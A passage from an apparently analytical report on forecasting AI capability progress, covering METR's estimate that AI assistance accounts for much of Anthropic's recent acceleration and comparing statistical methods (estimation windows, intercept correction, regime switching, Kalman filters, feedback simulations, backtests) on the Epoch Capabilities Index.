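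The earlier rate could also be wrong. METR acknowledges that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025. If its normal rate had been 20 points a year instead of 15, the later 29 would be a speed-up of 1.45. When METR included models from all developers, it found a speed-up of 1.4. Bot Mutiny describes two explanations METR gives for the difference between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies, which would make the other companies' scores a less reliable guide to real progress.

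All these figures concern tasks with answers that are easy to check. METR says this may exaggerate the improvement in less clearly defined work. But METR also cites signs that AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, so it is unclear whether the figures overstate or understate progress.

### Ruling out compute

METR is confident that faster scaling of training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute kept growing, but growth at the same rate as before would only sustain the old slope. METR had the internal records to check whether that growth had sped up. This is the strongest part of its attribution because it checks one specific cause against direct measurements.

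If compute growth did not speed up, something else must have grown much faster. With the first section's invented growth rates, algorithmic efficiency would have had to grow 25-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold to double the rate of progress. The size of that increase helps explain why METR found the result surprising, and it suggests that the index may exaggerate the gain.

A break could come from better use of compute even if total compute grew no faster than before. A company could, for example, move a larger share of its compute into reinforcement learning, as in the temporary speed-up described above. METR also had compute figures for each kind of training, but the public can't check how it weighed them.

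### How METR reached about 80%

METR guesses that AI assistance causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but stresses that this is very uncertain. The 80% applies only to the extra speed. If Anthropic's rate of progress has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI assistance supplies about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it the rate would be about 1.2. Progress with AI assistance would then be about 1.6 times as fast as without it, assuming that AI contributed little before October 2025.

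The estimate relies on METR having ruled out faster growth in compute as an explanation, and on interviews and surveys suggesting that AI assistance roughly doubles the pace of progress. Staff told METR that AI mostly helps human researchers and contributes little on its own, though METR sees signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

The survey answers are much more dramatic. In informal Slack polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae notes that METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. For example, if AI speeds up half of a project 12-fold but leaves the other half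 unchanged, perhaps because researchers must wait for training runs, the whole project is only 1.8 times as fast.

METR had criticised similar evidence before. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it objected to the small sample and framing of an internal survey, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR (2026) also warned, when introducing its own survey on AI use in May, that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

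Output data are less subjective but still hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) argued that the increase still implies researchers' total output more than doubled, provided the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. In a simple economic model in which code contributes a third of research output, eight times as much code doubles output, because 8^(1/3) is 2. If the share were a fifth, output would rise by only about half.

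According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a claim of fourfold productivity would be literally true only if AI were as useful as letting every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. The post describes this as very unlikely.

METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the speed-up of late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research, not AI assistance. But a single trend line since October 2025 implies a roughly constant rate of progress. If AI's share of the extra speed rose from, say, 20% to 80%, the contribution from everything else must have shrunk by three quarters over the same year.

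That could happen if a temporary boost from reinforcement learning faded while AI assistance grew. The rate may also have risen during the year, and METR mentions signs that some growth rates have increased further. The series has too few models at its end to show which is right.

### Did Anthropic speed up later than OpenAI?

Nostalgebraist's simpler explanation is that OpenAI and Anthropic got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, and Anthropic got it a year later. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025, but the frontier's rate did not double twice. Few people credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough to have caused it.

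An earlier speed-up at OpenAI would explain why METR found a smaller speed-up across all developers. METR's baseline for Anthropic covers March 2024 to October 2025. If OpenAI was already improving faster for most of that period, the baseline for the whole industry would be higher and the later increase smaller.

A change in which company leads can also make an aggregate grow faster even though no company's own growth has sped up. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the example of revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. As Anthropic's share of the total grew, combined growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. Similarly, a frontier series bends upwards when a faster-improving company overtakes a slower one.

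The delayed-boost explanation works only if Anthropic scaled up its reinforcement learning late, since Bengio and colleagues report that all major general-purpose models already used reinforcement learning for reasoning by October 2025. METR saw Anthropic's reinforcement-learning data and still attributed most of the present acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can't evaluate METR's reasons, so the two explanations are still hard to tell apart using public information.

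OpenAI is a possible comparison group. Its researchers also use coding agents, so if they doubled Anthropic's speed, they should have had some effect on OpenAI's speed too. The public index shows no significant second break up to June 2026, which fits the delayed-boost explanation better, but OpenAI may have used its agents less effectively or kept its best models unreleased. However, the TasteVal benchmark shows a break in the compute multiplier at OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025, which fits the delayed-boost explanation less well.

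Future results should help show what caused Anthropic's speed-up. If it came mainly from reinforcement learning, it should fade once that training can grow no faster than the total budget. If it came from AI assistance, it should persist and perhaps increase as the assistants improve. In that case, there should also be a delay between a new model's arrival and its effect on progress, because it can only improve the models that researchers develop after they start using it.

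### Anthropic's earlier estimates

METR's figure followed several from Anthropic. The company's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to Mowshowitz, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. Adding newer unreleased models then raised the estimate to 1.9. Each new model changes the estimated slope for the whole period since October 2025, so the rising estimates don't show that progress sped up further in those six weeks.

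Anthropic's August risk report estimated how much faster its research was going than it would have gone without AI. The public version put it at significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. It argued that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and that the public version understated the acceleration overall.

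METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In November, METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

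These estimates are too uncertain to reliably distinguish a factor of 1.97 from a factor of 2. A policy that changes at exactly 2 therefore also needs a rule for intervals that include 2, such as METR's 1.5 to 2.8.

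## Forecasting when the trend has changed and may change again

A forecaster who suspects a break has to decide how much of the history to fit, which econometricians call the *estimation window*. Starting the window before the break is sometimes better than starting it at the break. The earlier data bias the forecast because they come from a process that has since changed, but they also make it less sensitive to noise, because a line fitted to more points depends less on each one.

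Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that keeping some data from before a break can reduce the expected squared error (the squared bias plus the variance). The older data help most when the break is small, when few observations have arrived since, and when the series was less noisy before the break than after it.

### Three windows for one forecast

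Suppose we want to forecast the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) on 1 January 2027. The last record in Epoch AI's September 2026 table is Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. The table below gives forecasts from lines fitted to three windows that all end with that model. The last column shows how uncertain each line is on the target date if scores scatter around it by 1.16 points, as they have since September 2024.

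| Window | Points per year | Forecast | Standard error of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 record-setting models | 13.6 | 168.7 | 0.6 |
| The 13 since September 2024 | 14.2 | 170.0 | 0.9 |
| The last 6 | 17.4 | 172.8 | 2.2 |

A break can be highly significant and still make little difference to a particular forecast. The Chow test gave an F of 53.5 for the break in September 2024, more than ten times the threshold, but dropping all five models from before the break raises the forecast by only 1.2 points. The difference is small because the jump at the break happened to offset the slow growth before it.

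*A near optimal test for structural breaks when forecasting* (Boot and Pick, 2017) provides a test of whether dropping the old data would make a given forecast more accurate. This is a stricter requirement than a change in the parameters. The test statistic is the squared gap between the forecasts with and without the old data, divided by the extra variance from using the shorter window. For the first two rows, this is 1.47 / 0.41, or about 3.6. The statistic would average 2 if both windows were equally accurate, and it must exceed 7.0 to show at the 5% level that the shorter one is better. The evidence therefore slightly favours dropping the early models, but it is far weaker than the evidence that a break occurred.

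Boot and Pick find that when the forecaster knows the date of a break in advance, modelling it improves the forecast only if the break's effect exceeds one standard deviation of the forecast. If the date is unknown, that threshold rises to as many as three standard deviations.

The six-model window gives the highest forecast, but its slope has a standard error of 1.6 points a year, compared with 0.6 for the 13-model window. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest at least two or three observations per parameter. A straight line has two parameters, so six models is about the shortest a window should be.

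### Letting past forecasts choose the window

*Cross-validation* is a way to choose a window by how accurately it would have forecast past observations. The forecaster sets aside the most recent observations, forecasts each one from the data before it, and repeats this with windows that start at different points. The table shows the results for the last four records. The typical miss is the square root of the average squared error.

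| First model in the window | Typical miss | Forecast for 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.2 | 168.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.9 | 171.8 |
| o1-mini | 1.4 | 170.0 |
| o3 | 1.6 | 170.3 |

The best of these windows starts with Claude 3 Opus, so it drops GPT-4 but keeps the four other models from before the break. Dropping GPT-4 alone moves the forecast by 3.1 points, more than dropping all five models from before the break. Four test forecasts are too few to trust this ranking of the windows, though, and the best window's trend line is steep partly because the jump of September 2024 is fitted as ordinary growth.

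Pesaran and Timmermann compared such methods on artificial series of 100 to 200 observations, with 5,000 simulations per case. When there was no break, cross-validation without an estimated break date reduced accuracy by only 2% or 3%. Estimating the date first usually helped when the break was large. For small breaks, the date estimates were too poor to be useful, and averaging forecasts from many windows often worked better. Late breaks were especially hard to date. In series of 100 observations with a large break after the 75th, the estimated date was the 62nd on average.

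Averaging forecasts from different windows doesn't require a date for the break. For the ECI, 13 windows end with Claude Fable 5 and contain at least six models. Their forecasts range from 168.7 to 173.5 and average 171.2.

Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, worked out when averaging forecasts from different estimation windows helps for a series that grows by a constant average amount plus noise. With 100 observations and no break, averaging raises the expected squared error by about 1% of the noise variance compared with using all the data. If the average growth changes by one standard deviation of the noise, averaging lowers the expected squared error by roughly a third of that variance. Averaging is therefore a reasonable choice for a forecaster who doesn't know whether a break has occurred.

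A more refined method gives each observation its own weight. According to *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024), the best weights after one sudden break are constant within each regime but differ between regimes. If the parameters change slightly but continually, the best weights decline roughly exponentially with age. The paper notes that there seems to be no fully satisfactory procedure for choosing a window or weights.

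### Restarting from the latest score

All window methods work poorly right after a break, when there are too few new observations to fit. For this situation, David Hendry and his colleagues developed *robust devices*, simple forecasting rules that adapt quickly to a shift without modelling its cause.

One of them, *intercept correction*, adds the latest forecast error to the next forecast. For a trend line, this means keeping the slope but restarting from the latest score. Here is what it does to the three ECI forecasts:

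| Window for the slope | Line extended | Restarted from Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 168.7 | 170.2 |
| The 13 since September 2024 | 170.0 | 170.5 |
| The last 6 | 172.8 | 172.3 |

The first two forecasts are now only 0.3 points apart. Restarting carries any error in the latest score into the corrected forecast, and record scores tend to be too high.

The correction would have helped much more in 2024. The five records up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a slope of 2.3 points a year. A forecaster who kept that line and never refitted it would have missed the 12 new records from o1 in December 2024 to Claude Fable 5 by an average of 21 points. Restarting the line from each new record before forecasting the next would have reduced the average miss to 1.8 points.

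Eleven of the 12 restarted forecasts would still have been too low because the slope was wrong. These small errors add up over a long horizon. A single forecast for June 2026, restarted from o1-mini in September 2024, would have missed by 22 points instead of 29. Intercept correction works well after a level shift but helps little with a long-range forecast after a slope change.

A forecaster can also adapt the slope by assuming that the latest rate of change will continue. *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-Correction Models* (Hendry, 2004) explains why this crude rule can beat a carefully built model. The latest change already reflects every influence on the series, including those the forecaster left out or doesn't know about. In an example based on British money holdings, a shift makes the standard model miss by 0.05, more than three times the usual error, and the model keeps missing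 by that much in every later forecast. One period after the shift, the rule misses by only about 0.005 on average.

A forecast that extends only the last change is noisy, because the random error in that change carries over into the forecast. In the ECI, the last change was 0.77 points in 47 days, and the one before it was 3.16 points in 49 days. Extending the last change gives 165.9 for January 2027. The same method applied one record earlier would have given 178.0.

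Castle and Hendry, in *Seeing into the Future*, recommend averaging several recent growth rates to reduce this noise. Using average growth over the last four steps gives a forecast of 171.0, compared with 175.7 one record earlier, so successive forecasts differ by about 5 points instead of 12.

Both devices need at least one observation from after the shift. Before then, a forecaster can sometimes estimate the size of the shift from other series or earlier episodes. *postshock* (2026) describes software that takes the correction from other series that have already had a similar shock. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) applies a related idea to the 2021 inflation surge, using forecast errors from 1978 and 1979. Its more robust version averages errors over many starting dates, because choosing a single reference period is somewhat arbitrary.

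Such borrowing could have worked for the first reasoning models. In Epoch AI's data, the reasoning models released by late January 2025 come from three developers. The table below compares one from each with the developer's best earlier non-reasoning model:

| Developer | Earlier model | Reasoning model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (August 2024), 129.1 | o1-mini, 136.6 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3, 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | 6.6 |
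| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 136.2 | 1.0 |

Adding the average gain of 5.1 points to Anthropic's best score of 134.3 gives a forecast of 139.4 for its first reasoning model. That model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 141.8 that February, so the forecast was 2.4 points too low. Assuming no change would have been 7.5 points too low. The gains in the average ranged from 1.0 to 7.6 points, so the forecast would have needed a wide interval. Nobody could have made it before o1-mini, because there was no earlier case to use.

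### Switching between regimes

A *regime-switching model* treats change as part of the process being forecast, whereas the methods so far correct a forecast after a change has happened. The economist James Hamilton introduced the best-known version in 1989 to describe how the American economy alternates between growth and recession. The model assumes that the series is always in one of a few unobserved regimes and has a fixed probability of switching at each step. The forecaster estimates the regimes' growth rates and switching probabilities from the data, then updates the probability that the series is in each regime whenever a new value arrives.

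Suppose that an AI index gains 2 points a quarter in a slow regime and 4 in a fast one, with random variation of 1.5 points in both. Each quarter, it has a 90% chance of staying in its current regime. A forecaster who puts the probability of the fast regime at 30% then sees a gain of 4.5 points. The update has three steps:

1. **Allow for a switch.** Before the new score, the probability of the fast regime this quarter is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 34%.
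2. **Compare the likelihoods.** A normal curve has a relative height of 0.95 for a gain half a point above average and 0.25 for one 2.5 points above. The first applies in the fast regime and the second in the slow one.
3. **Combine them.** The new probability is 0.34 × 0.95 / (0.34 × 0.95 + 0.66 × 0.25), or about 66%.

Allowing for another possible switch, the chance of being in the fast regime next quarter is 63% and the expected gain is 3.3 points. In later quarters, the probability moves back towards 50% and the expected gain towards 3 points.

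If the index has alternated between the two rates in the past, this model can raise its forecast after just one or two large gains. But the benefit depends on how certain the forecaster is about the current regime. In the example, knowing the regime for certain would reduce the expected squared error for next quarter's gain by 20%, compared with always forecasting 3 points. If the forecaster can assign only a 66% probability to one of the regimes, the reduction is 2%.

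The model has a worse problem with a new kind of shock, because it contains only two regimes. If the index gains 10 points in a quarter, the model assigns more than 99% probability to the fast regime, the closer of the two, but still forecasts a gain of only 3.8 points for the next quarter.

No recent preprint appears to fit a regime-switching model to AI performance over time, and the available series are too short to support one. A two-regime model requires estimating at least two growth rates, two switching probabilities and a noise level, but the 18 ECI records contain only one clear switch.

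The series' 18 points can show that two periods had different growth rates, but they provide almost no information about how long a regime lasts. The fast regime continued through all 12 steps between the 13 records since September 2024, so the best estimate of the probability of leaving it is zero, which would make it permanent. But a 22% probability of leaving at each record would still produce 12 stays in a row 5% of the time. With that probability, and at the recent pace of one record every 53 days, the regime would last only about eight months on average.

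Hamilton's model also assumes that regimes recur, as recessions do. But AI developers are unlikely to forget how to train reasoning models. Progress could slow again for other reasons, though not necessarily to its old rate.

### A slope that drifts

A *local linear trend* lets both the level and the slope change gradually. The usual way to estimate it is the *Kalman filter*, which predicts each new score from the current level and slope, then corrects both according to the error. As *SpecKCast* (2026) explains in an engineering context, the filter handles irregularly spaced data because the time between observations enters its equations. This is useful for AI models, which come out at irregular intervals. The filter also calculates the uncertainty of each forecast before the new score arrives.

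We can apply the filter to the 13 ECI records since September 2024. We assume the usual scatter of 1.16 points and a slope, measured in points a year, that typically drifts by 5 over twelve months. Just before GPT-5.5 Pro came out in April 2026, the estimated slope was 14.5 points a year and the predicted score was 159.7. The model scored 161.7, or 2.1 points more. In response, the filter raises the level by 0.9 points, a little under half of the error, and the slope by 2.3, to 16.8 points a year. Claude Fable 5 then scored slightly below its predicted value, which lowered the slope to 16.5.

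The drift rate determines how strongly the filter reacts. If it is zero, the result is the ordinary straight line:

| Typical drift in the slope over a year | Current slope | Forecast for 1 January 2027 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.2 | 170.0 | 168 to 172 |
| 5 points a year | 16.5 | 171.9 | 167 to 177 |

These intervals take the noise level and drift rate as known, but the 13 scores provide little evidence for choosing between the two rows. The data are only about 1.1 times as likely with drift as without it, so the forecaster has to choose the drift rate largely by judgement.

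The filter suits an ongoing acceleration, such as the gradual adoption of a new training method, because the slope can rise a little with every release. It adapts too slowly to a sudden jump. After a jump of 10 points, part of the increase would be treated as a steeper slope, and the forecasts would overshoot for several releases. A forecaster who knows a jump has happened can prevent this by temporarily raising the assumed variability of the level. Because the filter needs no list of possible regimes, it can eventually follow a kind of change that is absent from the earlier data, but it can't predict such a change before it happens.

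### Allowing for breaks that have not happened yet

A forecast that accounts for every past break can still be overconfident if it assumes there won't be another. *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2004) presents a Bayesian method that allows for new breaks during the forecast period. The method treats the parameters of each regime as draws from a common distribution. It uses past breaks to estimate how long regimes last and how much they differ, and averages the forecast over the breaks that might come next.

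A small mixture shows how this works. Start with the straight line through the 13 recent records, and suppose there is a fixed chance each year that the slope will change. The change is equally likely to be up or down, has a standard deviation of 7 points a year, and happens at most once. The forecast is then a weighted mixture of futures without a break and futures with a break at each possible time. The table gives the half-width of the 90% interval, counted from Claude Fable 5's release:

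| Yearly chance of a slope change | Seven months ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None | ±2.4 | ±4.4 |
| 5% | ±2.4 | ±5.7 |
| 20% | ±2.6 | ±14 |

The possibility of another break hardly affects the forecast for January 2027, because the slope is unlikely to change that soon and a change would have only a few months to take effect. Over three years, the chance of a change reaches 49% in the bottom row, and the effect of an early change would have years to accumulate. The central forecast for June 2029 is about 204.5 in every row, but the interval widens from 200–209 to 190–219.

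The yearly chance of a slope change matters a lot for a long forecast, and the data barely constrain it. If the slope changed once in the 3.2 years the records cover, a 90% interval for the yearly chance runs from about 2% to 77%. The size of future changes is even harder to estimate from a single example. A forecaster can look for evidence in other technologies or in longer AI series, but has to decide how relevant they are.

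This is the only method here that allows for a shock before it happens. It widens the interval without predicting what the shock will be or when it will come. A shock far larger than any in the assumed distribution would still push the outcome outside the interval.

Ge and colleagues assume the opposite, that no new breakthrough will follow reasoning. Their product of S-shaped curves has no later component, so when they extend the forecast to the start of 2029, capability levels off while METR's exponential keeps rising. The mixture could serve as a compromise by giving each future breakthrough some probability, so that the forecast includes both the plateau and the continued rise. Nobody can estimate that probability well from METR's data either.

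### Simulating feedback from AI to research

A *structural simulation* calculates changes in the slope from assumed causes, whereas the statistical models above treat them as random. It can therefore represent a mechanism that has no full precedent in the data, such as AI systems speeding up the research that produces better AI systems. Ho and colleagues extrapolate a single linear trend but acknowledge that this kind of feedback could make progress faster.

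A minimal simulation needs only one equation. Suppose that an index gains 14 points a year, 6 from growing compute and 8 from research. Let G be the total number of points gained since the start. Each point speeds up research by a rate a, because better models are more useful to researchers, but makes further improvements harder to find by a rate b. The gain in the next year is then

6 + 8 × e^((a − b) × G)

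If a is 0.05 and b is 0.03, each point raises the speed of research by about 5% and the difficulty by about 3%. After a first-year gain of 14 points, the second-year gain is 6 + 8 × e^0.28, or 16.6. The simulation repeats this calculation for each later year. Here are the total gains for three combinations:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.03, b = 0.05 | 14 | 26 | 37 | 47 |
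| a = 0.04, b = 0.04 | 14 | 28 | 42 | 56 |
| a = 0.05, b = 0.03 | 14 | 31 | 51 | 80 |

All three cases include feedback, but progress accelerates only when research speeds up faster than it gets harder. After two years, the outer cases are less than 5 points apart, about the same as the spread among the three-window forecasts for January 2027. By year 4, they are 33 points apart. A short series can therefore fit all three cases and do almost nothing to narrow the long-range forecast.

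The AI Futures model, from a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, is a much more detailed simulation of this kind. It models the automation of coding and of research judgement separately, and includes the compute available for experiments. This helps because one input can limit the gains from the others, as when coding gets faster but researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish.

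Simulations handle known shocks to inputs more naturally than trend models do. To study a spending freeze, a forecaster can cut the 6 points from compute and reduce the research term if experiments also need more chips. Simulating a shock still under way requires current measurements, such as METR's estimate of how much AI assistance contributes to Anthropic's progress. A new mechanism has no effect in a simulation until someone adds it to the equations.

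The detail can also make a simulation look more certain than it is. Running it thousands of times with different values of a and b gives a smooth distribution of outcomes, but if the forecaster guessed the ranges for a and b, the distribution only shows what those guesses imply.

### How these methods have performed in economics

Economists have tested many of these methods on real data, usually with much longer time series than are available for AI. Their results give clearer support to simple corrections than to elaborate models of change.

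Castle and Hendry plot successive two-year forecasts of US output around the 2008 recession. The forecasts kept predicting a return to the old path while output fell, and they didn't improve until output was near its lowest point. For British output from 2008 to 2012, a robust forecasting device had a much smaller bias and average squared error than a conventional model when forecasting one period ahead. Castle and Hendry caution that such a device doesn't describe the economy well and that policymakers shouldn't use it for that purpose.

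Robust devices also have a drawback in calm periods. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, reports that removing the parts of a model that are vulnerable to shifts can improve forecasts but increases their variance. Smoothing can offset some of that increase. The survey adds that several of these corrections turn the model into a very simple forecasting rule, which is often hard to beat.

Many breaks do not matter for forecasting. In a large set of US economic and financial series, Boot and Pick found that breaks worth modelling were two to three times rarer than a standard test indicated. Forecasts that allowed only for the breaks worth modelling were substantially more accurate on average than forecasts that allowed for every break the test found.

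Averaging forecasts across estimation windows has a good but modest record. When Pesaran and Pick forecast weekly returns on futures for 20 stock-market indices, it had the lowest error overall, ahead of rolling windows and forecasts that used only data from after an estimated break, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. In simulations, *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) found that choosing the window by past performance reduced the typical error by at least 28% compared with using the full sample when the process was unstable, and lost little accuracy when it was stable.

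Short windows can also understate risk by leaving out earlier turbulence. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* gives the example of the financial crisis, before which many analysts had estimated risk from recent calm years. A forecaster who fits only the smooth ECI trend since September 2024 could make the same mistake. One option is to estimate the slope from recent models but use the longer history to set the width of the interval.

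*Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) cites evidence that a model which describes a past shift well can forecast worse than one that ignores it. The paper runs corrected and uncorrected forecasts side by side and gives more weight to whichever has been more accurate. However, Pesaran and colleagues' future-break model forecast US Treasury bill rates better than methods that ignored breaks, particularly at long horizons, where the mixture example also shows the largest effect.

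Castle and Hendry find that averaging a standard model, a robust device and a simple autoregression often comes close to the best available accuracy one step ahead. A similar average for the ECI in January 2027 might combine the forecasts from the straight line since September 2024 (170.0), the same line restarted from Claude Fable 5 (170.5) and the drifting slope (171.9), which gives 170.8. They also stress that no known method protects against a shift that happens after the forecast. For a date several years away, the assumed chance of such a shift will usually matter more than the choice among these three methods.

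## Scoring forecasts made across a break

A method that fits past data well can still forecast badly, so the best way to judge it is to score its forecasts of data it was not fitted to. Most of the evidence comes from backtests because few people published numerical forecasts of AI performance before the 2024 break.

### Running a backtest

An *expanding-window backtest* refits the method and makes new forecasts each time the analyst adds an observation.

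We can run such a test on the 13 reasoning models that have set records on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since September 2024. The first window ends with the fifth of them, o3-pro, in June 2025, and the last ends with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. The table gives the typical miss, in ECI points, for three forecasts: a line through the records since September 2024, a plain line through all records since GPT-4, and a forecast that the record will not change.

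| Time ahead | Forecasts | Line since September 2024 | Line since GPT-4 | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | 12 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 3 to 6 months | 13 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 6.0 |
| 6 to 12 months | 11 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 11.3 |

The index rises so steadily that any rising line beats a forecast of no change. The plain line is harder to beat, but the forecast from the shorter window beats it at every horizon, and by the largest margin at the longest one.

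Analysts can make a favourite method look good by reporting only the horizon at which it wins. When Epoch AI compared eight curves in April 2026, it scored them at five horizons, from the next observation to a year ahead, but chose six months as the main horizon in advance. It also dropped observations one at a time to see whether the ranking changed, and counted a curve among the best performers if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials.

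The shorter window's forecast errors barely grow with the horizon, even though a wrong slope should cause larger errors over a longer time. This is because most of the longest forecasts come from the first two windows, whose slopes of 14.4 and 14.0 points a year were, by luck, very close to the later rate of 14.2.

*Coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside a method's intervals, and for 90% intervals it should be about 90%. The standard intervals around the shorter line contained seven of the eight next records, and GPT-5.5 Pro missed its interval by less than a tenth of a point. Seven of eight is close to 90%, but intervals that cover only 70% of outcomes would also contain at least seven of eight about a quarter of the time.

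Good coverage is also easy to get with useless intervals. By the end of March 2025, three records had followed the break. A line through them forecasts 162.6 for 9 June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. But a 90% interval based on three points extends 45 points in each direction, so almost any outcome would have fallen inside it. The *interval score* penalises both width and misses. For a 90% interval it is

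width + 20 × distance by which the outcome falls outside

and lower is better. The three-point forecast scores about 90. The forecast from the summer of 2024 in the second section had a much narrower interval for the same date, 126 to 141, and scores 15 + 20 × 21.5, or 445.

### How a backtest can mislead

The table contains 36 forecasts but only eight outcomes. Seven of the forecasts are checked against the same outcome, GPT-5.5 Pro's high score, and the shorter line was too low in all seven. Counting these as seven separate failures would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

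All eight outcomes also come from the regime that followed the 2024 break, so the backtest shows only how well a straight line worked within that regime. Adding more records from the same regime wouldn't show how well the method would handle another break.

Revisions to a model's score can change how accurate a forecast appears. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI Confirms GPT-5.5 Pro at ECI 159* gives the model's first published score, 159, while Epoch AI's September 2026 table lists 161.7. The line through the earlier reasoning records predicts 159.4, which is 0.4 points above the first score and 2.3 points below the second. A fair test would state in advance which edition of the table it will use to score the forecast.

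Hindsight is harder to remove. The shorter window starts in September 2024 because analysts later saw a break there. A fair backtest has to include the search for the break, using only the data available at each date. A search that requires three models on each side could not have placed a break just before o1-mini until 31 March 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro became the third record-setting model after the break. For the first six months of the new regime, the method would have had to forecast some other way, and its score should include the errors from those months.

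### The ECI trend against GPT-6 Astra

Epoch AI's September 2026 trend can be tested without hindsight, because it uses data from 1 September and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later. For 3 September, Epoch AI gives a trend value of 165.3, with a 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8. Astra scored 167 on a later edition of the index, a new record. The forecast was 1.7 points too low, equal to about six weeks of progress, and the score was well inside the interval.

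Here is how the three windows from the previous section would have done on the same date:

| Forecast | Value for 3 September | Astra's score minus forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No change since Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 4.5 |
| Line through all 18 records | 164.3 | 2.7 |
| Line through the 13 since September 2024 | 165.3 | 1.7 |
| Line through the last 6 | 167.1 | −0.1 |

The six-model line did best, but this is little reason to prefer it. The change of edition alone could account for the differences, since GPT-5.5 Pro's score moved by 2.7 points between editions. Refitting every line to the later edition, with Astra left out, would give a cleaner comparison.

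The result also doesn't rule out a recent break, because if the pace of progress had doubled in June, the new trend would still have been within Epoch AI's interval on 3 September.

The result also depends on the day the forecast is checked. On 27 August, the trend was at 165.0, but the best score in the table was still Claude Fable 5's 162.5, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had come out in July without setting a record. As a forecast of the best available model, the trend would have been 2.5 points too high that day and 1.7 points too low a week later. Epoch AI built its interval for the next record-setting model, so the right day to check it is that model's release date. Someone who wants to know how good the best model will be on a given day should choose that day in advance.

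The choice of index can even affect which model sets the next record. Artificial Analysis (2026) has Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on its Intelligence Index.

### Forecasts of agent benchmarks

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, published forecasts for January 2026 after backtesting six methods on 38 models. Two of the methods predict a benchmark score directly, from training compute or release date. The other four first predict a general measure of ability, then convert it into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve. One such measure is a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The other is the *first principal component* of the benchmark scores, a weighted average that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The table shows the typical miss for frontier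 models in percentage points:

| Intermediate measure | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best two methods start from a model's release date, which reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. For their actual forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues chose the second-best method because nearly all frontier models have the Chatbot Arena rating it uses.

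One paper predicted that by January 2026, a model with a simple set of tools would solve 54% of the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, and the best publicly known agent would solve 87%. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a score of about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5. The same model solved about 74% on the benchmark's own leaderboard for a minimal agent.

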